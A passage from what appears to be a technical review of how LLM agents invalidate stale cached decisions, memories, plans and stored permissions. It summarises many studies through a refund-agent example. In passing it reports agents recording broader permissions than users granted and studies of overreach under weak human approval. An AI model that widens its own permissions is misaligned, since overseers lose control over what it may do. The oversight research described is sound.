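*TwinHash* (Yun, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache whose key for a stored model response covers the model's identifier, the full text of the prompt and the settings that control randomness. If the returns policy is in the prompt, changing one word of it changes the key. However, only exact repeats match. In the paper's tests, agents that tried many alternative solutions to a problem often sent identical prompts, but agents that worked straight through a task, including one in customer service, reused no model responses. A refund agent would therefore need to match versions exactly but customers' messages loosely. The AWS guidance suggests keys based on a tool's inputs or a query's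 meaning, and doesn't mention policy or model versions.

Checking version numbers can also discard decisions that are still valid. If the shop corrects a typo in its policy and the version changes, every stored decision stops matching. Wu and Canedo (2026), in *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, measured a similar effect with agents that call a billing service. When the service rejects a request, it suggests a fix, and the agent stores the fix for next time. Each fix comes with the name of the data table it depends on, and each response lists the current version of every table. If a table's version has changed, the agent discards the fixes that depend on it.

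One such table lists the promotional code for each subscription plan. When one plan's code changed, the whole table got a new version, so the agent also discarded correct codes for the other plans. After such changes, five of the seven models tested never applied the right stored fix on the first attempt. Discarding only the fixes for rows that had changed raised the first-attempt rate by 56 to 67 percentage points for three models and by 48 and 11 points for two others. It did not raise the rate for the other two. The shop could similarly give each clause of its policy its own version, but it would then need to know which clauses each decision used.

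Wu and Canedo's service also sends a fingerprint of its rules with every response, including successful ones. The fingerprint changes when a rule changes but not when ordinary data does. An agent can therefore learn about a new rule before one of its stored fixes fails.

Stored entries can also work differently with different models. Given identical suggestions, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied valid fixes on the first attempt every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so at most 11% of the time, because it tended not to add fields missing from the original request. An operator who changes models should therefore test whether the new model uses the old entries properly, even if the entries are still correct.

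Guided reuse needs version labels too. An upgraded model that sees its predecessor's verdicts in the prompt may follow them, as several models did in the experiments on precedents. Nobody seems to have measured how many old judgments survive a model upgrade in working systems. *SemanticALLI* (2026), which describes a cache for data-analysis agents, does treat versioning as a major concern when software libraries or the data layout change.

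### Clearing entries when something changes

An event can also trigger invalidation. When a customer cancels an order, for example, the program can delete every cached copy of that order's details. This is faster than waiting for expiry and more selective than changing a global version number, but the program must receive notice of the change and be able to identify the entries it affects.

TwinHash caches the results of tool calls and keeps a counter for each record, table or file. It raises the counter whenever a session changes that item or an outside source reports a change. The cache key for a tool call includes the counters of everything the call reads, so an old result stops matching once any of those counters rises. TwinHash runs each tool repeatedly before caching its results, and excludes tools that give different outputs for the same input.

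Yun and colleagues removed these safeguards one at a time and counted how often the cache returned a wrong result.

| Safeguard removed | Wrong hits |
|---|---|
| Checks that repeated calls give the same output | 251 of 10,330 (2.4%) |
| Change counters, for reads repeated after a write | 22 of 103 (21%) |
| Separation between code repositories, for shell commands | 126 of 126 (100%) |
| None | 0 |

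All of these were exact matches. For example, the command "Show me the file" can be identical in two repositories but refer to a different file in each.

The researchers then replayed recorded work while other users or outside programs changed the data. A cache that detected only changes made in its own session, or only those that passed through the cache, returned outdated results for up to 66% of database hits and 93% of file hits. These rates are high partly because the researchers changed the data often, in one case altering a database row after about half of all statements. When every change was reported in time, TwinHash returned no outdated results and could still answer 7% to 79% of reads from the cache, depending on the tool. The lowest rates are partly due to searches that scan a whole table, because a change to any record invalidates their results.

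This protection depends on the report arriving before the next read, and some sources never send one. Over 65 days, the results of 28.6% of web searches changed, although 97% of searches repeated within a task returned the same results. TwinHash therefore reuses web results only within a single task. An agent can instead fetch the source page again and compare it with the stored copy, which requires a download but no model call. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses such a comparison to measure how many cache hits are stale. The comparison can overcount stale hits, since a page can change without affecting the answer.

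ToolCacheAgent's planner infers which changes affect which cached entries. For each WRITE tool, it lists the READ results to clear and matches their inputs to the WRITE call's, so deleting order 512 also clears the stored details of order 512. In a replay of 582 tool calls from a simulated retailer, this reduced wrong results from 35 to 6.

The remaining six show what the tool descriptions left out. In five cases, a canceled, returned or modified order changed a customer's gift-card balance, but the planner hadn't linked orders to balances. In the sixth, a lookup by name and postal code returned the wrong result after a customer moved. The planner had labeled that lookup STATIC, treating its answer as permanent.

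These systems cache tool results, which usually depend on a few identifiable records. A refund verdict can depend on the order, the delivery date, the returns policy, the clearance list and someone's idea of what counts as damage. The first four have records to watch, but staff can change that idea in a conversation that no computer logs.

### Retiring an entry when it stops working

Even without a signal, repeated failures may reveal that an entry is out of date. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory a key for its subject and a value for its content. The shop's memory might have the key "refund window for damaged goods" and the value "30 days". A new observation with the same key supports the memory if the values match and conflicts with it if they differ.

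After s supporting and f conflicting observations, TEPA estimates the chance that the memory still holds as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 act like one imaginary supporting observation and one imaginary conflicting observation, so a memory with no evidence starts at 0.5. Eight supporting observations raise the estimate to 9/10, or 0.90. Three conflicts then lower it to 9/13, or about 0.69.

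That isn't nearly low enough to remove the memory. TEPA's threshold is 0.3, applied after at least five observations. A memory with eight supports would need 21 conflicts to fall below it, and one with 100 supports would need 235, so the entries an agent has relied on most are the slowest to be removed.

TEPA therefore relies mainly on a second rule: once a key has at least three outcomes, TEPA revokes the memory if its recent success rate falls below 0.34. If "recent" means the last three outcomes, the three conflicts in the example remove the memory at once. If it means the last ten, removal takes seven conflicts. A longer window makes TEPA slower to adapt but less likely to discard a good memory after a few unlucky results. TEPA moves revoked memories to an archive, where people can inspect them. A memory can return from the archive if its value becomes correct again.

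Zhou and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which the tool that worked changed without warning. After the change, an agent that kept all its memories succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. Clearing the memory after failures raised the rate to 79.6%. TEPA reached 95.0%, but only 21.1% without revocation. Most of the full version's errors came in the first few tasks after a change, before enough conflicts had accumulated. In a separate test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that also tried out new memories before using them did no better overall than an agent with no memory.

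The results are strong evidence that outdated memories can be worse than none, but the main tests were easy for TEPA because simple programs made the choices and every observation came with the correct key. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success rate after the change fell to 77.7%.

Recognizing that two statements concern the same fact can be the hardest part. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When asked for the current value, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time. A system that overwrote old statements by matching full names ranked the right one first 97.2% of the time, but that figure fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A more flexible name matcher raised it to 71.4%, or to 83.1% when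 the system kept the old statements and applied the matcher to the question.

Murshed also found that putting the newest statement first isn't always enough. Sorting the top search results by date put the right statement first 92.5% of the time, but the old one usually remained in the results. One of the two models that answered from these results was less accurate than it was with unsorted ones. In another comparison, two memory systems returned the same top statement for every question, but only one had removed old versions. When the statements showed no dates, answers based on that system were 29.5 points more accurate with one model and 65.6 points more accurate with the other.

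A refund agent may never get a signal that a cached decision was wrong. A customer who gets an undeserved refund is unlikely to complain, and if the agent counts silence as support, each mistaken payment makes the entry look more reliable. Customers are more likely to complain about wrong refusals, so retiring entries in response to complaints would gradually make the shop more generous, even if its written policy stayed the same.

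### Models often miss that a memory no longer holds

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a capable model with access to the whole history notices outdated memories by itself. It used 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without explicitly contradicting it. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions breaking a leg.

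The researchers asked three questions about each scenario. The first was directly about whether the old fact still held. The second assumed that it did, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as help planning the week's commute, where a good answer depended on the change. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

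| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

When asked directly, Gemini usually answered that the old fact no longer held, but when a question assumed the fact was still true, it accepted the assumption most of the time. Customers often write with such assumptions, as in "since you refund damaged items within 30 days", and an old rule in the agent's memory would further support them. All the models also did worse overall when the change affected the old fact only indirectly, as with the broken leg. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and the other models from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

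Most of the established memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested didn't help. When new information arrived, LightMem, the best of them, found the relevant old entry in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new information.

CUPMEM, the researchers' own system, makes this judgment a separate step. When new information arrives, a model reviews related entries and keeps each one, marks it as outdated, replaces it, or records that the current value is unknown. The last option would be useful for cached decisions, since a shop often knows that a verdict is no longer safe before it knows the right one. CUPMEM greatly improved answers to the first two kinds of question, but the agent still failed more than 60% of the time on ordinary requests.

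### Changes between checking and acting

An agent's information can also go out of date within a single run. Suppose the refund agent checks that nobody has refunded an order, spends a few seconds working out the amount, and then pays. If an employee issues a refund during those seconds, the customer gets the money twice. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. In 56 of them, the agent checked something that could change before the agent acted on it. They tested three defenses with GPT-4o. Rewriting users' requests to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's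 own plans. Combining the check and the action into one tool cut the average gap between them in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defenses, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. The improvement was small, and so was the test. Combining the check and the action still seems the most useful of the three for payments, because a single operation such as "refund this order unless someone already has" leaves very little time for anything to change. However, it only works for conditions that ordinary code can check.

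The longer an agent runs, the more time there is for files it has already read to change. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, gave agents 40 questions to answer from a set of files and changed the relevant text just after the agent had read it. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 correctly based on the updated files. A message that a file had changed raised this to 26, and requiring the agent to view the exact changes raised it to 36. With another model, GLM 5.2, the message helped mainly when the agent then reopened the file.

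The researchers' own system, Concord, records which file each passage in the agent's context came from. When a file changes, Concord corrects the passage, or removes it and prompts the agent to reread the file. With Concord, each of the three models tested answered all 40 questions correctly and used fewer tokens than it did without help. The prototype detects only edits made through one tool, so it would miss a change made by another program. It also corrects only the text that the agent read, not any summary, plan or decision the agent has already based on the old version.

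## Withdrawing a decision when its reasons fail

Version numbers and change counters work when a program knows which records an entry depends on. But a decision can depend on a chain of earlier decisions, so the change that makes an entry wrong may happen several steps away. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that verifies software and publishes it to a registry.

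In the first session, the user pastes a list of components and asks the assistant to check them. According to the list, a library uses a machine-learning model, and the model's signature depends on a signing key. All three pass, and the assistant records this in memory. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security notice that revokes the key and names no other component. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library.

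The memory still records that the library passed, which was true when the assistant wrote it. The library would now fail because it depends on a revoked key. An agent with an ordinary memory of facts published the library anyway, along with two other objects whose support had failed, without checking any of them.

No false statement ever entered this memory, so a filter for false or malicious entries would have found nothing. A time to live would have helped only if it had happened to expire before the last request. A version number in the cache key would have helped only if it had covered everything the library depends on.

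The refund agent could have the same problem. Suppose a supplier warns the shop that a batch of kettles has weak lids. The agent concludes that cracked lids in that batch are manufacturing faults, and then decides customers with those kettles don't need to send a photo. If the supplier later withdraws the warning, the supplier will mention the batch but not the photos.

### Why the agent can't tell a stale verdict from a sound one

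An agent with a long memory usually reads only a few records for each request, about ten in most of these tests, chosen because they resemble the request. A request about the library retrieves the verdict on the library but may well miss the notice, which shares no name with the request or the verdict.

Wang and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing two memories that are identical except that one contains a record that the signing key has failed. If the agent retrieves no record about the key in either case, it receives the same text and has no basis for deciding differently. But it should hold the library back if the key has failed and publish it otherwise. To be right in both cases, the agent has to run the check again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

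A more capable model can't solve this, because the information it needs isn't in its prompt. Reading more of the memory helps, but not enough. In tests where the model could see the whole memory both when writing to it and when reading from it, the agent still published 25% of the objects with a failure somewhere upstream.

Even when the agent has retrieved a record about a failed component, it often misses the connection to the object it is deciding on. The evidence comes from objects that the agent's memory wrongly showed as passing and that it decided on without a check. The agent published 645 of the 657 objects for which it had retrieved nothing about the failed component, and 199 of the 318 for which it had retrieved something.

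### Tether records the reasons along with the verdict

The researchers' solution, Tether, relies on a difference in timing. When an agent reaches a verdict, the facts behind it are usually in the same conversation. When one of those facts later fails, the verdicts that depend on it are usually out of view. Tether therefore records the links at the first point and uses them later:

1. After each session, a model writes short records of what the agent learned. With each verdict, it lists the exact versions of the objects that the verdict depends on. The library's verdict lists version 3 of the machine-learning model, and that model's verdict lists version 4 of the signing key.
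2. When a failure comes up, the model records it for the object that failed. It doesn't have to find everything that depends on that object.
3. When a new request arrives, an ordinary program follows the links from each passing verdict through the whole memory. If it reaches an object that has failed or has no settled verdict, or one with a newer version on record, it shows the original verdict to the agent as unsettled.

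The agent sees that the library has no settled verdict and runs the check. It doesn't see the links or the reason the verdict is unsettled. The search takes less than a tenth of a millisecond and doesn't require a model call.

"Unsettled" is deliberately weaker than "failed", because a newer version of a component doesn't prove that the old one has stopped working. Tether leaves the stored verdict unchanged and repeats the search at every request, so the verdict counts as passing again once all its support is restored.

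### Safety and cost compared with the alternatives

The researchers tested Tether on FALLOUT, a benchmark that generates long simulated histories about software, research data and manufactured parts. A program tracks which objects actually pass. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines, and any notice names only the object that failed. All the memory systems were built from the same recorded conversations. In the main test, GPT-6 Luna judged 2,903 objects and was told to reuse what its memory established and check only what memory left open.

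The table shows how often the agent published an object that should have failed because of something upstream, and the average number of checks it ran per object.

| Memory | Upstream-failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-MEM | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain facts, clearing every verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
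| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 affected objects, compared with 844 when its memory held plain facts. The plain memory used the same records and retrieval method but lacked Tether's links, so the links account for nearly all of this difference. The agent with Tether also ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

A-MEM and Graphiti look fairly safe mainly because the agent didn't rely on them. It rechecked most objects even before anything had failed, so memory saved little of the work it is meant to save.

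Clearing every verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks, because the agent had to recheck nearly every unaffected object. The benchmark's failures come late and close together, which favors this approach. In real use, notices keep arriving, so an operator who cleared every verdict each time would end up checking almost everything. Clearing only the verdicts that share a recorded fact with the failed object worked for direct dependents but missed about half of those further away.

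In another test, the agent received the upstream records and had to work out the consequences itself. It published 2.6% of the affected objects, about nine times as many as with Tether. Following a chain of links is mechanical, and an ordinary program does it more reliably than a model reading the same records.

Tether causes some unnecessary work. It withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still sound, always because a newer version of some component existed. A successful recheck doesn't clear this condition, so the agent has to repeat the check each time it needs the verdict.

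### Tether depends on complete links

In the main test, users stated the dependencies in the same message as their request for a check. The researchers also generated 20 worlds in which the dependencies could arrive in a separate session.

| When the user stated the dependencies | Links recorded | Upstream-failing objects published, Tether | Upstream-failing objects published, plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|
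| With the request for a check | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

The search itself worked well. The agent published 1 of 370 affected objects when every link in the chain was present, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. The model that writes the records had failed to record links that had to be added to an older verdict or that were outside the few records it had access to.

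Missing links do more damage in longer chains. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of d links is broken with probability 1 − (1 − p)^d. With one link in ten missing, a chain of three is broken 27% of the time. The agent with plain facts published about 71% of failing objects three or more steps from the failure, so an agent relying on three-link chains with those gaps would publish roughly 19% (0.27 × 0.71) of the failing objects at the end of them. The researchers deleted links at random and got results close to this formula.

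A weak model can also fail to record the failure itself. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both wrote the memory and used it, it still published 30% of objects with an upstream failure under Tether, down from 78% without it. About half of the remaining errors involved a missing link, and the rest involved a failure the model had never recorded. For objects that had themselves failed, this model did worse with Tether than with plain facts. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Tether lowered the share of objects published despite an upstream failure from 20% to 0.6%.

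The researchers then used 24 real security notices about libraries for the programming language Go. When the user forwarded a notice and asked for a new check, the agent with Tether published none of the objects with an upstream failure, while the agent with plain facts published 62%. When the user casually mentioned only a range of affected versions, both memories still showed most of those versions as passing, and the agent published about two-thirds of them.

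Wang and colleagues conclude that if the links are incomplete, an agent that must avoid even one wrong publication should still check everything. Clearing every verdict is a reasonable compromise because it doesn't need links. In the 20 worlds with separated dependencies, it let through none of the 451 affected objects and needed fewer checks than checking everything.

FALLOUT makes rechecking easier than it would be for many agents. Its check is always right, so the agent can resolve an unsettled verdict with one call. It also states every dependency somewhere in the conversation, so it doesn't test whether a model can infer an unstated one.

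### Current facts, outdated plan

A similar failure can happen when one agent makes a plan and another carries it out. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a planner that stores a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels, which creates a new version of the requirement, but nobody replaces the plan. A second agent retrieves the latest version of each and ships the order, even though the planner based the plan on the old requirement.

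The researchers distinguish three versions of each input to a plan. F is the version the planner used, C is the version that the agent carrying out the plan now holds, and H is the version held by the input's owner, the program responsible for keeping it current. Ordinary freshness checks test whether C = H. The plan itself is current only if

F = H

for every input that the action depends on. In the shipping example, C and H are both version 4 of the requirement, while F is version 3.

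Their system, PlanFence, makes this comparison just before an action with outside effects. When a planner stores a plan, application code attaches the identifiers of the records the planner was given. PlanFence later uses these identifiers to find the inputs the application has declared relevant, and requests the current version from each owner. The action goes ahead only if F, C and H all match. Otherwise, PlanFence fetches whatever has changed and requests a new plan. If the new plan also fails the comparison, or if a record is missing, PlanFence blocks the action.

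The researchers tested how much the recorded inputs matter using S-Bus, an existing validator that tracks what an agent has read during a session. When the same session made the plan and acted on it, S-Bus detected all 30 conflicts. When another session took over the plan, S-Bus detected none of 30, because the new session had read only the revised requirement. Once the researchers supplied the versions that the planner had used, it detected all 30. PlanFence recovered those versions from the plan itself and detected 29 of 30; the other trial timed out during start-up.

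In 30 live workflows with five agents each, a requirement changed after the planning stage. Agents that refreshed only their facts carried out the outdated action every time, though the comparison is harsh because they refreshed after choosing the action. In another version, the agent refreshed first and chose correctly in 28 of 30 workflows, but an auditing agent with old information then undid the correction, so none of the workflows succeeded. All 30 succeeded with PlanFence, which also passed the validated inputs to the auditor. A central database with the same links worked equally well, so the benefit comes from keeping the links and doesn't require PlanFence's design.

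Some evidence suggests this happens without researchers arranging it. In 30 earlier workflows with no validation, the agent carrying out the plan had an outdated requirement in only three. In 15, the agent had the new requirement but still took the wrong action from an old plan. Chen and colleagues defined this measure after seeing the runs, so they treat the result as motivation for their experiments.

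A planning agent might decide to refund a kettle under returns policy 6 and leave the payment to another agent. If policy 7 takes effect before the payment, the paying agent may pay anyway, even with the new policy in its prompt, because its job is to carry out a finished decision. PlanFence would stop the payment if the application had declared the policy as an input.

A plan can pass the comparison and still be wrong. When nothing had changed, two of the 30 recorded decisions were still wrong for the task. The comparison also doesn't cover inputs that the application fails to declare. Declaring too many inputs only causes extra replanning and blocked actions, but that can be a serious problem when inputs change quickly. In a simulation where replanning took two seconds and relevant inputs changed twice a second, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. Inputs can also change between the last comparison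 and the action, so a payment still needs the combined check and action described earlier.

### Passing a change along the chain

Tether gives every unsupported verdict the same label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose four labels that depend on how a change affects a record. An active record can support current decisions. A superseded record has been replaced by newer information. A record that needs verification depends on something that changed, and a historical-only record is mainly for questions about the past.

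In the PACMI example, a memory about a hotel supports a claim, which the agent uses in a booking decision. The agent then learns that the hotel has sold out for January 10. PACMI marks the memory as superseded, follows its link to the claim, marks the claim as needing verification, and then marks the booking decision as historical-only. A similar memory with no link to the superseded one stays active, even though a search by meaning would rank the two close together.

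PACMI keeps the old text. In the researchers' tests, a system that rewrote outdated memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. A shop needs its old decisions too, for example, to explain why it paid a refund in March that it would refuse in June.

PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, and the best alternative made 29. Most of this advantage probably came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. On the 100 questions that assumed one, the agent made 3 errors with this step and 50 without it. Without cascading, the step that passes a change from one record to the next, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.0574).

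Cascading was needed much less here than in FALLOUT. Each case contained only six old memories, and the answering model usually saw the new information together with the records it affected, so it could often work out the consequences itself. Links should matter more when the memory is too large for the model to read. PACMI's links also came from human annotations, so the test doesn't cover the stage at which Tether lost most of its safety.

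When information is corrected, a system may have to withdraw more than the decisions based on it. *PLACEMEM* (Ganguly, 2026) describes a customer-support agent whose operator corrects an outdated refund policy. Replacing the policy text doesn't remove the summaries, search indexes or stored computation that the system built from the old version. In a 48-turn pilot, a cache that didn't track these dependencies reused outdated material 17 times after corrections, while one that did never reused any. The pilot replaced the language model with a simple stand-in, so it tested whether the system marks the right material but provides little evidence about the quality of real answers.

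### Truth maintenance and its limits for language models

Researchers developed this idea in the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that attaches a justification to each of its beliefs and uses these to decide which beliefs still have support. When one belief changes, the program recomputes the status of every belief that depends on it. Tether and PACMI both cite Doyle's fuller 1979 article. According to *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990), Doyle designed the system as an independent module that could maintain beliefs for problem-solving programs in general.

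Doyle's system keeps a belief only while at least one reason for it is valid. Many agent memories instead keep a fact until a newer one contradicts it. In the software example, revoking the signing key doesn't contradict anything stored in memory about the library, so checking for contradictions would leave the verdict in place.

A justification in Doyle's system can also be the absence of a belief, which covers conditions like the missing train in the earlier bus example that Soar's learned rules could lose. The refund agent relies on a similar condition when it approves a refund because a kettle is not on the clearance list. Tether's links point to particular objects, so they would cover the kettle's absence from the list only if the list were a versioned object.

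Classical systems received their dependencies explicitly. An agent that reasons in ordinary language has to recover them from text, and people leave many of them out. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that knows a user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a 3 pm review is possible, and plans to schedule it. When the user later mentions a flight that afternoon, the first fact is clearly out of date, but nothing directly contradicts the conclusion.

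The StateGraph system searches for possible links between records, then uses a model to judge whether each link's conclusion would still hold if its premise failed and nothing else changed. If the conclusion would fail, the link is strict. If the premise only contributes to the conclusion, the link is weak, and when the premise later fails, StateGraph treats the conclusion as uncertain but does not withdraw it.

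This question helps separate dependence from similarity. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an existing travel itinerary. A later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate the itinerary, although both concern travel, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation that depended on the old one.

A conclusion can also still hold after one of its reasons fails, if another reason supports it. Suppose the refund agent accepted a cracked lid as a manufacturing fault because of the supplier's warning, and the customer later sent a photo showing the same fault. If the supplier then withdraws the warning, the photo still justifies the refund. StateGraph checks for such independent support before it withdraws a conclusion. Without that check, its rate of unnecessary withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 21.0%.

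The researchers wrote 50 test cases, and in 40 of them a change affected further conclusions. On those 40, StateGraph identified the affected conclusions with an F1 score of 79.5%, compared with 64.3% for the researchers' version of CUPMEM. F1 combines the share of affected conclusions a system found with the share of its findings that were right. On all 50 cases, StateGraph's F1 for recovering the links themselves was only 61.7%, far below Tether's results on clearly stated dependencies, though the two tests aren't directly comparable.

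The researchers didn't record how many times they ran each system. A single model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so it may make the same mistake at every stage. Tether, PACMI and StateGraph share a lead author, so much of the evidence for this approach still comes from closely connected work.

Withdrawing a decision stops an agent from relying on a failed reason, but it doesn't ensure that the next decision will be right. *MemShift* (2026) points out that invalidation works well for software build systems and stored database views because rebuilding them from the same inputs gives the same result. An agent that decides a refund again, however, may repeat an old mistake or change its mind for no good reason.

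Drawing on truth maintenance, *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends recording the source, object, version and reason behind each claim, along with any outstanding checks. For Monday's refund, the agent would record the order and delivery records as the source, the kettle as the object, version 6 of the policy, and the customer's timely report of the damage as the reason. Such links could also show which later lessons a faulty one had influenced, so that the error could be removed from them too when the faulty lesson is deleted.

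### Remembered permissions

A permission is also a decision that an agent can store. If a manager approves one refund, the agent may treat the approval as standing permission. That permission depends on facts such as the amount, the recipient and the limits in force, and also on what the manager meant.

*Matoi* (Wang, 2026) separates the analysis of what an action would do from the authority to do it, which a single "approved" entry would combine. In the paper's example, an agent prepares a $73 refund and a notification to an internal help desk. The original grant covers refunds of up to $100, and current policy limits them to $80. Later changes affect the analysis and the permission differently.

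| Change after preparation | Analysis of the action | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| The dashboard gets a new color theme | Still valid | Check the current grant and budget as usual |
| The refund falls to $50 | Work out the effects again | The grant may still cover it |
| The notification would go to an outside address | Work out the effects again | Refuse it, because the grant doesn't cover that address |
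| The policy limit falls to $40 | Still valid | The $73 refund is no longer allowed |
| Confirmation of the payment gets lost | The outcome is unknown | Look up what happened, and don't assume permission to pay again |

Matoi reuses the analysis only while the facts it relied on stay the same, and checks the current authority separately each time. Wang calls this selective revalidation. A cache that stored only the final approval would handle the fourth case badly, because the action is the one the manager approved and only the limit has changed.

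With the same input format, reusing the analysis lowered the total cost by only 3.49% in a JavaScript version and 1.79% in a Python version. In each language, the results for five of the 12 kinds of test were compatible with no saving. The tests used scripted, synthetic tools. An operator who repeated the analysis each time would lose little, so the better argument for the design is that it prevents an old analysis from being treated as current permission.

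Even if the facts haven't changed, the original approval may not have been a considered decision. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the detailed questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Others skipped their usual review when they had to deliver quickly.

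The researchers conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure and shouldn't by themselves count as a stable preference. They cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. The rate could be that high because nearly all the requests are reasonable, because people have stopped reading them, or both. After 20 harmless requests, a careful user and one who approves everything may have identical records, which differ only once the agent asks to do something it shouldn't.

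The study relied on self-reports from volunteers and didn't observe their decisions or count mistaken approvals. Still, its findings are a good reason not to turn a history of clicks into a rule. They also show that approvals depend on circumstances that a short record would leave out. Of the 107 respondents, 82.2% were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Permission to delete files in a test folder is therefore weak evidence that a user would allow an agent to delete customer records.

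Writing rules in advance isn't an obvious solution either. Salerno and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules the participants wrote beforehand stopped less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it, though people had also explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

An agent that stores permissions should therefore record the exact action, its limits, the environment, the user's own words, and whether the user was setting a rule or answering a single prompt. It should ask again when any of these changes. In the permission-note tests described earlier, agents usually recorded a broader permission than the user had given, so a program should copy these details from the original request instead of letting a model summarize them. Approval for one refund of 300 euros would then cover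 only that refund, and the next customer's request would go back to the manager.

Refusals need the same care. Salerno and colleagues note that a user who rejects a request may object to one action or to the whole approach, and recommend that tools let users say which they mean. If an agent stores only "denied", later runs have no record of which the user meant.

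## Auditing decisions that were reused

An agent can withdraw a decision when it gets a signal that one of the reasons for it no longer holds. A decision that was wrong from the start may never produce such a signal, so operators also have to look for mistakes themselves. Ordinary review is bad at finding mistakes in reused decisions.

Suppose a manager at the shop reviews last week's refunds, including the one for Thursday's kettle, which had arrived six weeks before the customer wrote. Under direct reuse, the log contains a message, a match, an approval and a successful payment, but no new reasoning for the manager to check. If the program copied Monday's explanation into the log, the refund looks even more justified, because "the customer reported the damage within 30 days" is a good reason, though it was true only of Monday's kettle.

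Nothing else in the log stands out. No tool returned an error, and the reply was faster than usual. The manager may also be unable to tell which rules the agent applied. If the shop cut its refund window to 14 days on Wednesday, Thursday's approval relied on an outdated rule, but the log shows only Thursday's date.

Guided reuse produces new reasoning, but that reasoning may leave out the old cases that shaped the decision. In the Airbnb example, DeepSeek justified the refund by citing the policy and didn't mention the old cases.

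### What a trace can prove

A trace is the record of what an agent read, wrote and did during a run. Two surveys from June 2026 suggest that there is still little research on using traces to audit agents' memories.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It finds more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve that information than on how to govern, correct or remove it. It describes rollback (undoing a bad record and its effects) as the rarest capability. It also notes that the origin and scope of stored records are "rarely re-examined", even when those records determine what an agent does next. The survey covers published research, so companies may be doing more than it shows.

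In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review 71 works on tracing and distinguish between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. For Thursday's refund, the payment log shows what happened, and a link to Monday's entry would show what influenced the decision. Only the delivery record shows whether the refund was justified. A false memory, they write, "can cause an action while supporting nothing", so a log can trace a refund perfectly to its source without giving any reason to think the refund was right.

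None of the 26 benchmarks in the survey tests the whole chain from an agent's sources to its final action. Wang and colleagues found the surveyed works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some. They also found few systems with tamper-evident traces, which reveal whether anyone has changed them. A common way to build one is to store a hash of each record in the next record, so that an altered record no longer matches its stored hash. This can expose changes made after the agent writes a record, but can't show that the record was true when written.

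### What a reuse record should contain

To check Thursday's refund, the manager needs a record of Monday's decision and a record of how the agent reused it. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a format for the first record, called a decision artifact. The artifact lists the request, the versions of the policies in force, the circumstances at the time, the options considered, the chosen plan, the rejected options and the reasons for the choice.

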